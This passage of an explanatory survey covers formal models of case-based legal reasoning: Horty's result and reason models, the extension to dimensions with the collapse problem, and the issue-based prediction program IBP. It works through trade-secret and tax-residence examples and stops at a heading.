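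A burden of proof can decide a case that the precedents leave open. Bench-Capon's *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (1999) gives an abstract example in which factors A, B and C favor the plaintiff and D and E favor the defendant. The plaintiff won a case with all five factors, and the defendant won a case with A, D and E. A new case has A, B, D and E. The plaintiff's position is weaker than in the first precedent because C is missing, and stronger than in the second because B is present. Neither precedent forces an outcome, and more argument about them will not change this. With a burden of proof, the party that has to establish the claim loses. The precedents do not determine which party that is, so someone has to specify it separately.

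The dialogue also allows a challenge to the test's assumption that an additional factor for one side never weakens that side's position. Two medicines may each help a patient but be harmful together. Prakken and Sartor therefore do not automatically combine two rules for the same side into a stronger one, though they allow this as a default. Horty and Bench-Capon prefer to keep the assumption and treat a troublesome combination as a separate factor, which works if whoever lists the factors notices the combination in time.

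This flexibility requires more input. The test needs only each precedent's factors, the side each factor favors, and the outcome. The dialogue game also needs rules extracted from the judgments, common-sense rules, and the grounds for any priority that goes beyond the precedents. Prakken and Sartor do not explain how to extract the rules. If someone records Jo's decision as "aged nine or older ⇒ stay up", Emma does not need to broaden a rule on her second request, so Jack has no broadened rule to attack on the ground that she skipped her chores.

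Judgments with several steps are harder still. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures but told some customers the secret, the defendant bribed an employee, and the plaintiff won. The court may have thought that the security measures outweighed the disclosures, so the plaintiff had made enough effort to keep the secret. Or it may have thought that the effort was inadequate but the bribe mattered more. Both readings explain the outcome, but they give different priorities. In a later case with the same measures and disclosures but no bribe, only the first reading helps the plaintiff.

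## Horty's result model and reason model

John Horty's two models need much less input than the dialogue game and involve no exchange of arguments. Each takes a case base and a fact situation and determines whether the precedents force an outcome. The result model uses only the factors and outcome of each precedent. The reason model also uses each precedent's rule, meaning the factors for the winning side that the court held sufficient to outweigh all the factors for the other side.

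Prakken illustrates both models with six of CATO's factors, two precedents (c1 and c2), and a new fact situation (F1). π marks factors that favor the plaintiff, and δ marks those that favor the defendant.

| Factor | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | F1 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1: defendant deceived the plaintiff | yes | | |
| π2: defendant bribed an employee | | yes | yes |
| π3: plaintiff took security measures | yes | | yes |
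| δ1: information obtainable elsewhere | yes | yes | |
| δ2: product reverse engineerable | | | yes |
| δ3: plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | yes | yes | yes |

Both plaintiffs had told outsiders the secret, and in both cases the information was available elsewhere. The first plaintiff, who had taken security measures and was deceived, won. The second plaintiff lost, and the only factor in its favor was that an employee had been bribed.

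### The result model

For a precedent won by side s, let W be the factors that favor s and L the factors that favor the other side. For a new fact situation F, let F⁺ be the factors that favor s and F⁻ the factors that favor the other side. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

In the result model, deciding F for s is forced exactly when the case base contains a precedent won by s such that:

- W ⊆ F⁺, so everything that favored the winner is present again
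- F⁻ ⊆ L, so the other side has nothing new

The precedent still binds if the new case has extra factors for s or lacks some of the precedent's factors for the other side, because either difference makes the new case stronger for s.

Under c1, the plaintiff must win any case with at least π1 and π3 for the plaintiff and at most δ1 and δ3 for the defendant. Under c2, the defendant must win any case with at least δ1 and δ3 for the defendant and at most π2 for the plaintiff. F1 fits neither description, so it is undecided. It differs from c1 because there was no deception and the product can be reverse engineered. It differs from c2 because the information is not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures.

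### The reason model

Each precedent now also has a rule R, which is part of W. In Prakken's example, the rule of c1 is {π1}, so the court held that the deception alone was enough. The rule of c2 is {δ1, δ3}, so that court relied on both of the defendant's factors.

A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side. The model has three definitions:

- A decision with rule R ranks a reason X for the loser below a reason Y for the winner, written X < Y, exactly when X ⊆ L and R ⊆ Y.
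- A case base is consistent exactly when there are no two reasons X and Y for which it yields both X < Y and Y < X.
- A court may decide F for a side on a particular rule exactly when the case base stays consistent after the court adds the decision. An outcome is forced when no rule would let the court decide for the other side.

The decision in c1 gives the priority {δ1, δ3} < {π1}. It also gives {δ1} < {π1} and {δ1, δ3} < {π1, π2}, since the model assumes that removing a factor does not strengthen a losing reason, and adding one does not weaken a winning reason. The decision in c2 gives {π2} < {δ1, δ3}.

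To check consistency, one only has to compare pairs of precedents with opposite outcomes. Two such precedents clash exactly when each one's rule uses only factors that were on the losing side in the other. The two here don't clash, because nobody deceived the plaintiff in c2. If they did, a new case containing only the factors in their two rules would have to be decided for both sides, which is what it means for a case base to be inconsistent.

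The model limits a court's choice of rule as well as outcome. Suppose a plaintiff with the same two weaknesses as in c2 took security measures, and the plaintiff's employee was bribed. The court may rest a decision for the plaintiff on the security measures, or on the measures and the bribe together, but not on the bribe alone, because the court in c2 ranked bribery below those two weaknesses.

As Prakken notes, Horty proves that the two models force the same outcomes in consistent case bases if every rule contains all the factors that favor the winner. The result model is therefore a special case of the reason model, in which courts always announce the narrowest rule they can.

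### Checking for relevant differences

Trying out every rule that a court could announce would be tedious. Prakken proves that looking for relevant differences, as in the test he drew from HYPO, gives the same answer. With factors, a precedent won by s can differ from F in only two relevant ways:

- A factor in the precedent's rule is missing from F.
- F contains a factor against s that was not in the precedent.

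If the case base is consistent, a court must decide F for s exactly when some precedent won by s has no relevant differences from F. In the result model, where the rule consists of all of W, this is true even if the case base is inconsistent.

To prove this, suppose a precedent for s has no relevant differences from F. Its rule then applies to F, and every factor in F for the other side was already outweighed in the precedent. Any reason Z that a court could give for the other side is part of F⁻, so the precedent yields Z < F⁺. But a decision for the other side on Z would yield F⁺ < Z. These priorities are inconsistent, so the court has to decide for s.

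Conversely, suppose the precedents force a decision for s. Then a decision for the other side must conflict with some precedent, even if it rests on all of F⁻, the narrowest rule available. By the comparison of rules above, that precedent's rule is part of F⁺, and F⁻ is part of the losing side's factors in that precedent, so there are no relevant differences between the two cases.

The relevant differences between F1 and c1 are π1 and δ2, and those between F1 and c2 are δ1 and π3. Prakken proves that if two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from a new case, neither set of differences contains the other. A lawyer therefore cannot break such ties by showing that one precedent differs from the new case in all the ways the other does and more. Counting the differences would not help either. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* points out that one factor may easily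 outweigh several, and that the number of factors in a case depends partly on how the analyst divides up the facts.

### How much two precedents settle

Six factors, each present or absent, give 2⁶ = 64 possible fact situations. The counts below follow from Prakken's test, though they are not his own.

In the result model, c1 forces a win for the plaintiff if π1 and π3 are present and δ2 is absent. The other three factors may each be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 fact situations. The precedent c2 forces a win for the defendant if δ1 and δ3 are present and π1 and π3 are absent. This leaves two factors free, which gives 2² = 4 fact situations. Together the precedents settle 8 + 4 = 12 fact situations and leave 52 undecided.

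In the reason model, c1 no longer requires security measures. It applies whenever π1 is present and δ2 is absent, which leaves four factors free and gives 2⁴ = 16 fact situations. The rule of c2 already contains both of the defendant's factors, so its count remains 4, and the total is 16 + 4 = 20. The eight additional fact situations all involve a deceived plaintiff who took no security measures.

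*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses the same two precedents but gives c2 the broader rule {δ3}. Disclosure to outsiders is then enough for the defendant to win, whether or not the information is obtainable elsewhere. This raises the count for c2 from 4 to 8 and the total to 24.

Each factor in a precedent's rule halves the number of fact situations that the precedent settles, and so does each factor for the losing side that was absent from the case. A precedent therefore settles the most situations when its rule contains few factors and the case contained many factors for the losing side.

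Now suppose that a court has to decide F1, and finds for the plaintiff on the bribe alone. Its decision settles every fact situation in which π2 is present and δ1 is absent, which is 16. Four of these were already settled by c1, namely those in which π1 and π2 are present and δ1 and δ2 are absent. The total rises to 20 + 16 − 4 = 32, half of all the possible fact situations. The court had other options, all of them consistent with the two precedents:

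| Winner of F1 | Rule | Fact situations settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | π2 | 20 + 16 − 4 = 32 |
| Plaintiff | π3 | 20 + 16 − 4 = 32 |
| Plaintiff | π2 and π3 | 20 + 8 − 2 = 26 |
| Defendant | δ2 | 20 + 16 − 2 = 34 |
| Defendant | δ3 | 20 + 16 − 4 = 32 |
| Defendant | δ2 and δ3 | 20 + 8 − 2 = 26 |

A court settles more with a broader rule. Deciding a single dispute settles 12 or 14 further fact situations under a one-factor rule, but only 6 under a two-factor rule. Whether settling more is good depends on how much the court trusts its own judgment about cases it has not seen. If it finds for the plaintiff on the bribe alone, it has also decided for plaintiffs who took no security measures. A cautious court can add factors to its rule and leave those plaintiffs to a later court.

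Even after the broad decision for the plaintiff, some fact situations stay undecided that look as if the precedents should settle them. The three decisions now give this chain of priorities:

{δ2, δ3} < {π2} < {δ1, δ3} < {π1}

In the reason model, the fact situation {π1, δ2, δ3} is undecided, even though deception (π1) outranks a pair of factors that outranks bribery, and bribery outranks {δ2, δ3}. The model does not chain priorities, because each one has to come from a single decision. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* mentions an earlier model of Bench-Capon's that combines priorities into a stronger ranking. Chaining would force more outcomes, but they would rest on comparisons that no court had made.

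The test also leaves some easy cases open. If the defendant bribed an employee and has no factor in its favor, any judge would readily find for the plaintiff. Yet c1 and c2 do not force that outcome, because bribery is not the rule of any case that a plaintiff has won. Settling such cases requires an additional principle that a side with no factors loses.

An example with only six factors makes the models look more powerful than they are. CATO has 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or more than 67 million. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) argues that so many possible fact situations make it far too easy to avoid a precedent under the result model by pointing to some distinguishing factor, and that the reason model helps only to some extent. Suppose that 13 of the 26 factors favor each side, and that the winner of a precedent had four factors and the loser three. By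 the halving pattern, this precedent settles one fact situation in 16,384 under the result model. If the court relied on just one of the winner's four factors, the share rises to one in 2,048 under the reason model. Real disputes are not spread evenly over the possible combinations, so a precedent may well settle a larger share of actual lawsuits. But a case base would have to be large, or its cases very typical, to settle most of the disputes that come to court.

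### Why rewriting rules comes to the same thing

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that courts that narrow rules under the Raz/Simpson conditions may make exactly the same decisions as courts that keep their priorities consistent. The main idea is easiest to see with c1, whose rule is "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins".

Suppose that in a new case the defendant deceived the plaintiff, but the product is reverse engineerable. The court wants to find for the defendant for that reason. The rule of c1 applies, so the court has to add an exception:

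- If the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins, unless the product is reverse engineerable.

The product in c1 was not reverse engineerable, so the plaintiff still wins c1 under the new rule, and the Raz/Simpson conditions allow the change. The reason model also allows the decision, which adds the priority {π1} < {δ2}, because no earlier court has ranked those two reasons the other way.

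In another case, the defendant deceived the plaintiff, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. The court wants to find for the defendant because of the disclosure. It would need the exception "unless the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders". But the plaintiff in c1 had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and would lose c1 under the new rule. The conditions therefore forbid the change. In the reason model, the decision would add {π1} < {δ3}, which conflicts with the priority {δ3} < {π1} from c1.

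The general proof follows the same lines. Let a court decide F against the winner of some precedent, on a new reason Z. The court runs into trouble with the Raz/Simpson conditions when two things are true:

- The precedent's rule applies to F, so it needs the exception "unless Z".
- All the factors in Z were already present in the precedent, so the exception would reverse the precedent's own outcome.

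In the reason model, the decision clashes with the precedent when the factors in the precedent's rule are all among the losing side's factors in F, and the factors in Z are all among the losing side's factors in the precedent. These conditions restate the same two facts. The new rule may also need exceptions to protect older decisions, but the conditions are then the same with the roles of the two cases reversed. Since every inconsistency is a clash between two cases, a court can check the precedents one at a time. If it finds no clash, it can write all the exceptions it needs.

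As in the example of Emma and Max, the equivalence holds only if every exception is based on a reason that favors the other side. A court may add "unless the product is reverse engineerable", but not "provided that the plaintiff took security measures".

The proof does not show that courts weigh reasons. One could equally use the equivalence to defend rules, and *No Reasons* (2018) argues roughly this way against Lamond. It claims that the core of Lamond's account allows and forbids the same decisions as Raz's account of rules, but that Lamond needs several contestable assumptions to reach this result that Raz does not need.

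If two theories agree on every decision, the choice between them has to depend on something else. Horty prefers reasons partly because they separate distinguishing from overruling. If precedents bind through rules, a court changes an earlier rule whether it distinguishes or overrules. If they bind through priorities among reasons, a court that distinguishes only adds to the ranking, while a court that overrules takes back part of it. This helps anyone who keeps records of past decisions, because the record of an old case can stay as it is when a new case comes in, whereas a rule needs another exception every time a court distinguishes it.

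### When factors interact

Heat and rain challenge the assumption that an extra factor for one side never weakens it, as do the two medicines that help separately but harm together. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain may be pleasant on a hot day, so the two together may be a reason to go.

Suppose a runner had a free afternoon on a hot, dry day but stayed home because of the heat. Today she has another free afternoon, and it is hot and raining. Under both models, she must stay home again, because the heat is still a reason to stay home and the rain is another. If she would enjoy the run, the models give the wrong answer.

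For a variant of this example, *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* derives three factors from the two facts: hot, wet, and hot-and-wet. The third favors jogging. Today's fact situation then contains a factor for jogging that was absent on the dry day, which is a relevant difference, so the runner is free to go jogging.

An analyst can turn any counterexample of this kind into a new factor, but finding them all is hard. CATO's 26 factors form 325 pairs, and any of them might behave like heat and rain. An analyst who discovers such a pair only after recording a hundred precedents has to go back and add the new factor to every precedent that contains both old ones. Until then, the models will force outcomes that no court would accept, and the formal definitions don't provide a way to detect the problem. The assumption is safest for factors whose effects are well understood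 and largely separate. For example, a bribe looks bad for the defendant whatever else happened, while the effect of security measures may depend much more on whether there was still a secret to protect.

### Outweighed or excluded

A second objection concerns what a court does with the factors, rather than the use of factors itself. In the reason model, the court in c1 weighed the plaintiff's disclosure against the defendant's deception and found the deception weightier. Lamond describes precedents partly in terms of what Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. On this reading, the precedent means that once there has been deception, a defendant cannot rely on the disclosure at all, however weighty it is.

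The simplest way to make this reading exact is to say that a precedent's rule excludes every reason made up of factors that favored the losing side in that precedent. A court then may not decide a new case on a reason Z if some precedent's rule applies to the new case and excludes Z. These are the two conditions from the previous proof, so the two readings permit the same decisions, even though they sound like different theories.

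They give different results if exclusion applies to single factors instead of whole reasons. One court has held that deception outweighs the plaintiff's disclosure of the secret. Suppose that a third court has held that deception also outweighs the fact that the product is reverse engineerable, and that all three facts are present in a new case. If the precedents yield a list of facts that cannot defeat deception, both of the other facts are on it, and the plaintiff has to win. In the reason model the defendant may still win, because no court has weighed deception against the two facts together.

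*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* criticizes Lamond's description of courts as adding facts to the list of those insufficient to defeat a reason. Horty and Bench-Capon reply that a list of individual facts can't record that courts have yet to decide whether a combination of them would defeat the reason. Their version seems better here, because two weak objections can add up to a strong one, and a court that has rejected each separately hasn't necessarily rejected the two combined.

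Exclusion is still useful when precedents are persuasive but not binding, like decisions from another country. A judge may consider the ranking in such a precedent and then prefer her own. If the precedent excluded the opposing reasons, her own view of their weight would make no difference. A model can combine the two ideas, so that binding precedents exclude reasons and persuasive ones only rank them. The reason model is about binding precedents alone, and for those ranking is enough.

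### Courts that reinterpret the rule

The most serious difficulty is restrictive reinterpretation, which could let Jack make Jo's permission depend on Emma's chores. Mullins's legal example is the old doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

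The later court replaces the rule R with a larger set R′, where R ⊆ R′ ⊆ W. It may not change the facts or the outcome, or add anything to the rule that was absent from the case. Mullins proves that such a change never makes a consistent case base inconsistent, and that an outcome forced under the result model stays forced under the reason model after any such change.

If a court can add factors to a precedent's rule, the reason model collapses into the result model. Under the rule {π1} for c1, a deceived plaintiff must win even if she took no security measures and disclosed the secret to outsiders. A court that dislikes this result can declare that c1 also depended on the security measures, which changes the rule to {π1, π3}. The new plaintiff does not satisfy that rule, so the court is free to find for the defendant. Whenever the result model does not force an outcome, a court can likewise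 expand each relevant rule to include all the factors that favored the winner in its case, and then no precedent prevents the court from deciding as it wishes.

In the trade secret example, c1 and c2 settle 20 fact situations, but their facts and outcomes alone guarantee only 12 of them. If a court has also decided F1 for the plaintiff on the bribe, 32 situations are settled and 18 are guaranteed. The remaining situations stay settled only as long as later courts respect the reasons that earlier courts gave.

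One reply is to treat this as ordinary distinguishing. The absence of security measures would count as a factor for the defendant, so the new case would contain something that was not in c1. This is plausible for security measures, and Mullins thinks it works for a similar example about an unleashed dog on a plane, but he points out that it fails for other factors. A bribe favors the plaintiff, for example, but not having bribed anyone doesn't favor the defendant. Missing information is also a problem, since the record of a case may not mention whether an animal was on a leash. Prakken describes how Aleven went through CATO's factors one by one to determine whether the absence of each should count for the other side. Counting the absence of every factor this way would defeat the purpose of the reply, because every missing strength would become a new weakness and the reason model would again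 force no more decisions than the result model.

Horty considers this "negative distinguishing" to be implied overruling rather than legitimate distinguishing. Mullins largely agrees, and adds that it needs a different justification from distinguishing. A court that distinguishes can say that the earlier court never considered the new factor, whereas a court that reinterprets goes back on the earlier court's decision that the deception was enough.

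How much the stated reasons matter in practice depends on when courts may reinterpret them. Richard Re, who writes about precedent in American law, would allow a court to read a precedent more narrowly than its best reading only if the precedent is ambiguous. Under such a limit, a clearly stated rule would keep its full reach, and the difference between 12 and 20 would matter in practice. But as Mullins acknowledges, it is often hard to tell whether a court is interpreting an unclear rule or replacing a clear one. This question doesn't arise in the formal models because they take the rule of each case as given.

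## A tax residence example: features that come in degrees

A factor is either present or absent, but many disputes depend on how much of something there was. Suppose a taxpayer moves abroad for a while, and a court has to decide whether her fiscal domicile, the country where she counts as resident for tax, has changed. The decision depends on how many months she spent abroad and what share of her income she earned there. One could replace the number of months with a factor called "long stay abroad", but someone would have to choose how many months make a stay long, and a stay just over that threshold would count the same as one of ten years.

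The example comes from Prakken and Sartor's paper on the dialogue game. They left HYPO's dimensions out of their model but, as Horty later noted, saw "no theoretical objections" to adding them. Adding dimensions turned out to be harder than this suggested, and the tax dispute became the usual test for models that try to include them.

A dimension is a set of values with an order for each side. For a side s, v ≤ₛ v′ means that v′ favors s at least as strongly as v does. The order for the other side is the reverse. More months abroad favor "change" and fewer favor "no change", and the same goes for the share of income. The values don't have to be numbers, as HYPO's ranking of security measures shows. A fact situation F gives each dimension d a value F(d). Most of the models below need a value for every dimension, which is a limitation because a judgment may not mention what the taxpayer earned.

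### Thresholds for every dimension

The result model extends easily to dimensions. Precedent forces a decision for s on facts F exactly when s won an earlier case with facts G such that G(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every dimension d, meaning that the new case is at least as strong for s as the earlier one on every dimension.

Suppose that in the precedent the taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60 percent of her income there, and the court found a change of domicile. A second taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 percent of her income there. Under the result model, the precedent does not decide her case, because her stay was six months shorter. Her higher share of income earned abroad cannot make up for this, since the model has no way to weigh months against percentages.

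Suppose the first court explained that, with 60 percent of income earned abroad, a stay of at least 12 months is enough. This rule is complete because it sets a threshold R(d) for every dimension d. The first taxpayer's own facts must meet each threshold, so the court could have chosen 12 months or 30, but not 36, which is longer than that taxpayer was away. In Prakken's complete-rule model, an outcome is forced when the new case meets every threshold of a precedent with that outcome, so that R(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every d. The second taxpayer meets both thresholds, so the court must find a change. If courts always set their thresholds at the actual facts, this model is the same as the result model.

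Courts must choose thresholds that do not contradict earlier ones. Suppose another court has found no change, on the rule that a stay of at most 8 months with at most 60 percent of income is too little for a change. A third taxpayer has a stay of 15 months and 60 percent of income. Under the first precedent, the court must find a change, but it still has to choose a rule. If it rules that 7 months and 60 percent are enough, a later taxpayer with 8 months and 60 percent would have to both win and lose. The court can therefore lower the threshold to 9 months, counting in whole months, but no further.

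Whoever encodes the cases has to enter a threshold even for dimensions the judge never mentioned. If the judge said only that 12 months was enough, the encoder could enter either the actual 60 percent for income, which leaves lower shares for later courts to consider, or 0 percent, which makes income irrelevant. The judgment may not show which one the judge intended.

### How the stated reason lost its force

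Horty's first dimensional reason model, which he presented in 2017 and expanded in a 2019 paper, lets a rule mention only some of the dimensions. Its reasons, which Horty calls magnitude factors, are statements such as "the stay was at least 12 months", which favors change, or "the stay was at most 24 months", which favors no change. Otherwise the model works as it does with ordinary factors, so a decision ranks its rule above only those opposing reasons that were true in the case.

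Suppose the rule of the 30-month precedent was simply "at least 12 months". A court can still rule that the second taxpayer's residence did not change, on the ground that she was away for at most 24 months. She ought to win easily, because her 24 months abroad were twice what the rule required and the 75 percent of her income she earned there was a larger share than the first taxpayer's. But the first taxpayer stayed for 30 months, so "at most 24 months" did not apply in that case and the first court never ranked it below anything. The new decision ranks it above "at least 12 months", and no earlier ranking contradicts that.

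Horty proves that a court can do this whenever the new case is weaker than each precedent on at least one dimension. Suppose there are two precedents for change, one with a stay of 30 months and a 60 percent share of income, the other with 18 months and 80 percent. A new taxpayer has 24 months and 70 percent, so her stay is shorter than the first taxpayer's and her share of income is lower than the second's. The court combines both weaknesses in one rule, that a stay of at most 24 months with at most 70 percent of income means no change. Neither precedent fits this description, so the earlier courts have not ranked it.

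The reason model therefore forces an outcome only if the result model does. The converse also holds, so the two models coincide and the reasons that courts give make no difference. This result is called the collapse of the dimensional reason model.

The collapse can happen even when nothing comes in degrees. Horty shows how to turn a list of factors into two dimensions, one for each side, whose values are sets of factors. A larger set favors its side more. On the first night, Emma's value for staying up was the set of her age and her finished chores. When she asks again without having done her chores, the value is her age alone. With ordinary factors, Jack must let her stay up because of Jo's stated reason. After the translation, he can send her to bed on the ground that she has no more than her age in her favor. Ordinary factors don't allow this as a reason for bed, because a weak set of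 reasons for staying up still favors staying up.

Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, traces the collapse to this difference. A plaintiff can lose a factor without the defendant gaining one, but on a dimension, every step down for one side gives the other a new reason. Broughton also shows that the models can be made to collapse with ordinary factors.

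Broughton explains how something can hurt the plaintiff without helping the defendant, even though one of them has to win, by separating the strength of the reasons from the chance of winning. Learning that the defendant did not bribe anyone makes a win for the defendant more likely, but it need not give the court a reason to decide that way. This works well for bribery, but it is less clear that it works for months abroad, where a short stay does give the court a reason to find no change. The difficulty is that 24 months becomes such a reason merely because an earlier taxpayer stayed for 30.

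### Horty's repairs

In the same 2019 paper, Horty tries two restrictions on the rules that courts may use. Under the first, a court that wants to escape an earlier rule must rely on dimensions that the rule does not mention. If the earlier rule was "at least 12 months", the court deciding about the taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent can rely only on the share of her income earned abroad. But "at most 75 percent" was also true of the first taxpayer, so the first court already ranked that reason below "at least 12 months", and the later court must find change. If the later taxpayer had earned only 50 percent abroad, the court could rely on that and find no change.

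This restriction has the odd effect that a court can leave later courts less freedom by adding a condition to its rule. Suppose the first court had announced the more demanding rule "at least 12 months and at least 40 percent". The taxpayer with 24 months and 50 percent still satisfies it, but because the rule includes both dimensions, the later court has no unmentioned dimension to rely on. The more demanding rule therefore forces an outcome that the simpler rule left open. This is defensible, because a court that names 40 percent has said what share of income is enough.

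Under the second restriction, courts may use only acceptable rules, for example rules whose thresholds are salient values. If only whole years are salient, a court cannot rule against a taxpayer because of a 27-month stay. The lowest ceiling that covers 27 months is 36 months, which also covers the 30 months in the precedent and so cannot distinguish the two cases. A taxpayer with a 24-month stay could still lose, because 24 months is exactly two years. The result depends on which numbers people happen to find natural.

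Horty (2020), in *Modifying the reason model*, drops these restrictions and changes what a decision implies. As Broughton explains, a decision now yields a stronger ranking of reasons, so a later decision based on a reason that was not true in the precedent can still contradict it. By holding that 12 months was enough, the first court also ranked "at least 12 months" above "at most 24 months", even though the taxpayer in that case had stayed for 30. The taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent therefore wins, and the first court's stated reason matters again.

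In the TU Wien thesis *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, Chroust (2025) objects that the new definition is complicated and that strengthening a reason can make a consistent case base inconsistent. This cannot happen with ordinary factors, because adding factors to a rule only reduces the number of rankings that the decision yields. Chroust's alternative, the reduction model, translates each precedent and its reason into a precedent for the result model, then applies the simple a fortiori test. It forces more outcomes than Horty's repaired model does, and strengthening a reason no longer causes inconsistency.

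Horty has kept to the second approach. The last chapter of *The logic of precedent* (2025), "Dimensions and magnitudes", starts from the original reason model, shows that it has problems when features come in degrees, and concludes that the priority ordering itself has to be refined. Horty describes this chapter and the two before it as more tentative than the rest of the book.

### Switching points

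Rigoni (2018), in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, avoids the collapse differently, by fixing in advance which side each value favors. Every dimension has a switching point, a value or range of values that favors neither side, with values above it favoring one side and values below it the other.

Prakken, who worked out the formal details for the case where all switching points are known, illustrates the idea with three dimensions:

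| Dimension | Favors change | Neutral | Favors no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months abroad | 18 or more | 7 to 17 | 6 or fewer |
| Income earned abroad | 60 percent or more | 31 to 59 percent | 30 percent or less |
| House at home | gave it up | | kept it |

Suppose a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad, earned 75 percent of her income there and kept her house. The court found that her tax residence had changed because she had been away for at least 24 months, so it ranked 24 months abroad above keeping the house. The next taxpayer spent 27 months abroad, earned 50 percent of his income there and also kept his house. The result model leaves his case undecided because it is weaker than hers on both time abroad and income share. With switching points, the court has to find a change, because his stay meets the 24-month threshold and his income share is neutral, so it gives the other side no new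 reason.

A court can now distinguish a precedent in the same way as with factors, by pointing to a value that favors the other side and had no counterpart in the precedent. But a one-point difference at a boundary can determine whether the precedent binds the court. If the second taxpayer's income share were 31 percent, he would still have to win, even though the first taxpayer's was 75 percent. At 30 percent, his case would be undecided.

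The switching points can also conflict with what courts say. With the values in the table, 12 months is neutral, so no court could base a finding of change on a stay of "at least 12 months", even though the court in the original precedent did. The encoder would have to move the switching point to fit the judgment.

The encoder has to say which side a value favors without looking at a particular case. But whether earning 60 percent of her income abroad favors a change of domicile may depend on what the taxpayer did for a living or how long she was away. HYPO's designers thought the judge in the case should decide such questions, not the encoder. Horty's magnitude factors require less of the encoder, who takes reference values from individual judgments instead of setting them for all cases, but judgments often don't state these values.

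### Only the direction

Prakken's own proposal needs much less. The encoder records which direction on each dimension favors which side, and any thresholds in the court's rule, but does not have to decide whether 60 percent is a lot. The precedent forces the outcome of a new case if that case meets the rule's thresholds, whatever its values on the other dimensions.

The table below compares the models on one precedent with values of 30 months and 60 percent, in which the court found change based on the rule "at least 12 months". For the complete-rule model, the encoder has filled in the actual 60 percent. For switching points, the boundary for months is now 12 instead of 18.

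| New case | Result model | Complete rule | Switching points | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, 60 percent | change forced | change forced | change forced | change forced |
| 24 months, 75 percent | undecided | change forced | change forced | change forced |
| 24 months, 50 percent | undecided | undecided | change forced | change forced |
| 24 months, 20 percent | undecided | undecided | undecided | change forced |

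The last row shows the drawback of Prakken's proposal. A court may well think that someone who earned only a fifth of her income abroad is an exception to the 12-month rule, but under the model it cannot make that exception. Even a taxpayer who earned nothing abroad would have to win. The court would also have to follow the rule if the first taxpayer gave up her house and the next one kept his, as long as the rule did not mention houses. On dimensions outside the rule, the proposal is the strict view of precedent that Alexander defends.

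Prakken considers two ways to loosen it. The first would let a court distinguish a precedent whenever the new case is weaker on a dimension outside the rule. But this gives every unmentioned dimension an implicit threshold at its actual value in the precedent, which is the complete-rule model again. The second would let a court distinguish on any value outside the rule. It could then refuse the taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent because she earned too much abroad, which makes no sense. Prakken suggests a compromise in which encoders may mark a value as favoring a side when they are confident that it does, but need not otherwise. He leaves the details to later work.

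Such optional labels would also help with ordinary factors. The absence of a factor that favors one side need not favor the other. When a factor is treated as a dimension with two values, present and absent, Prakken therefore lets the encoder assign a side to both values, to one of them or to neither.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson think all these models put dimensions in the wrong place. In their view, dimensions organize the facts and help a court decide which factors are present, and precedential constraint then needs only factors. In the tax dispute, a court would first decide whether 24 months counts as a long absence, then weigh that factor against others. This keeps the simpler reason model and avoids the collapse. But before applying the reason model, the court still has to decide whether an earlier finding that 30 months was long enough commits it to anything about 24.

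## Deciding issue by issue: IBP and hierarchical models

The models described so far compare a new case with whole precedents. But a court deciding a trade secret claim answers several questions, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the defendant had to treat it as confidential. A precedent can settle one of these questions and have no bearing on the others. Stefanie Brüninghaus, another of Ashley's doctoral students, used this idea in a program that predicts who will win. Other researchers later used the idea in models of how precedents constrain courts.

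### From factors to a prediction

IBP, short for Issue-Based Prediction, dates from 2003. Its outline of the law comes from the Restatement of Torts, a widely used summary of American case law. A plaintiff has to establish two things:

- The information was a trade secret. This requires both that it was valuable and that the plaintiff maintained its secrecy.
- The defendant misappropriated it. This requires either that the defendant used improper means to get it, or that the defendant used the information and had a confidential relationship with the plaintiff.

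This gives five basic issues: value, secrecy, improper means, use, and confidential relationship. Each has its own list of CATO factors, and a few factors are on two lists. CATO had a separate factor hierarchy for each issue, and IBP joins them with "and" and "or".

IBP also sorts factors by strength. According to the definitions quoted in Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*, a knock-out factor describes conduct that trade secret law typically forbids or encourages, and it raises the favored side's chance of winning by at least 80 percent over the usual rate. A weak factor raises it by less than 20 percent. Chorley and Bench-Capon list deception by the defendant as a knock-out factor for the plaintiff, and a complete lack of security measures as one for the defendant. Their weak factors include the plaintiff's disclosures in negotiations and the product being reverse engineerable. If an issue has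 only weak factors, IBP treats it as not raised.

Ashley and Matthias Grabmair later agreed to reimplement IBP as an open-source program, openlcbr. A blog post about it, *Automating Case-Based Reasoning By Analogy*, sets out the rules. For each basic issue, the program works as follows:

1. If the new case has no factors on the issue, the program uses a default. The default favors the plaintiff on every basic issue except improper means, which has none, so there the program abstains.
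2. If all the factors on the issue favor the same side, it predicts that side.
3. If the factors conflict, it looks for past cases that contain all of them. If the same side won all of these cases, it predicts that side.
4. If each side won some of them, it tries to explain away the defendant's wins. It can do this when a knock-out factor sets the past case apart from the new one. If it can explain away all of the defendant's wins, it predicts the plaintiff, and otherwise the defendant.
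5. If no past case contains all the factors, it drops one of the plaintiff's factors at a time and searches again. If every search favors the plaintiff, it predicts the plaintiff. Otherwise it abstains.

The program then combines its results on the issues. The plaintiff must win every issue the law requires, but where the law requires only one of two issues, winning either is enough. If the program has abstained on an issue and the outcome depends on it, the program abstains on the whole case.

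### Lynchburg Lemonade again

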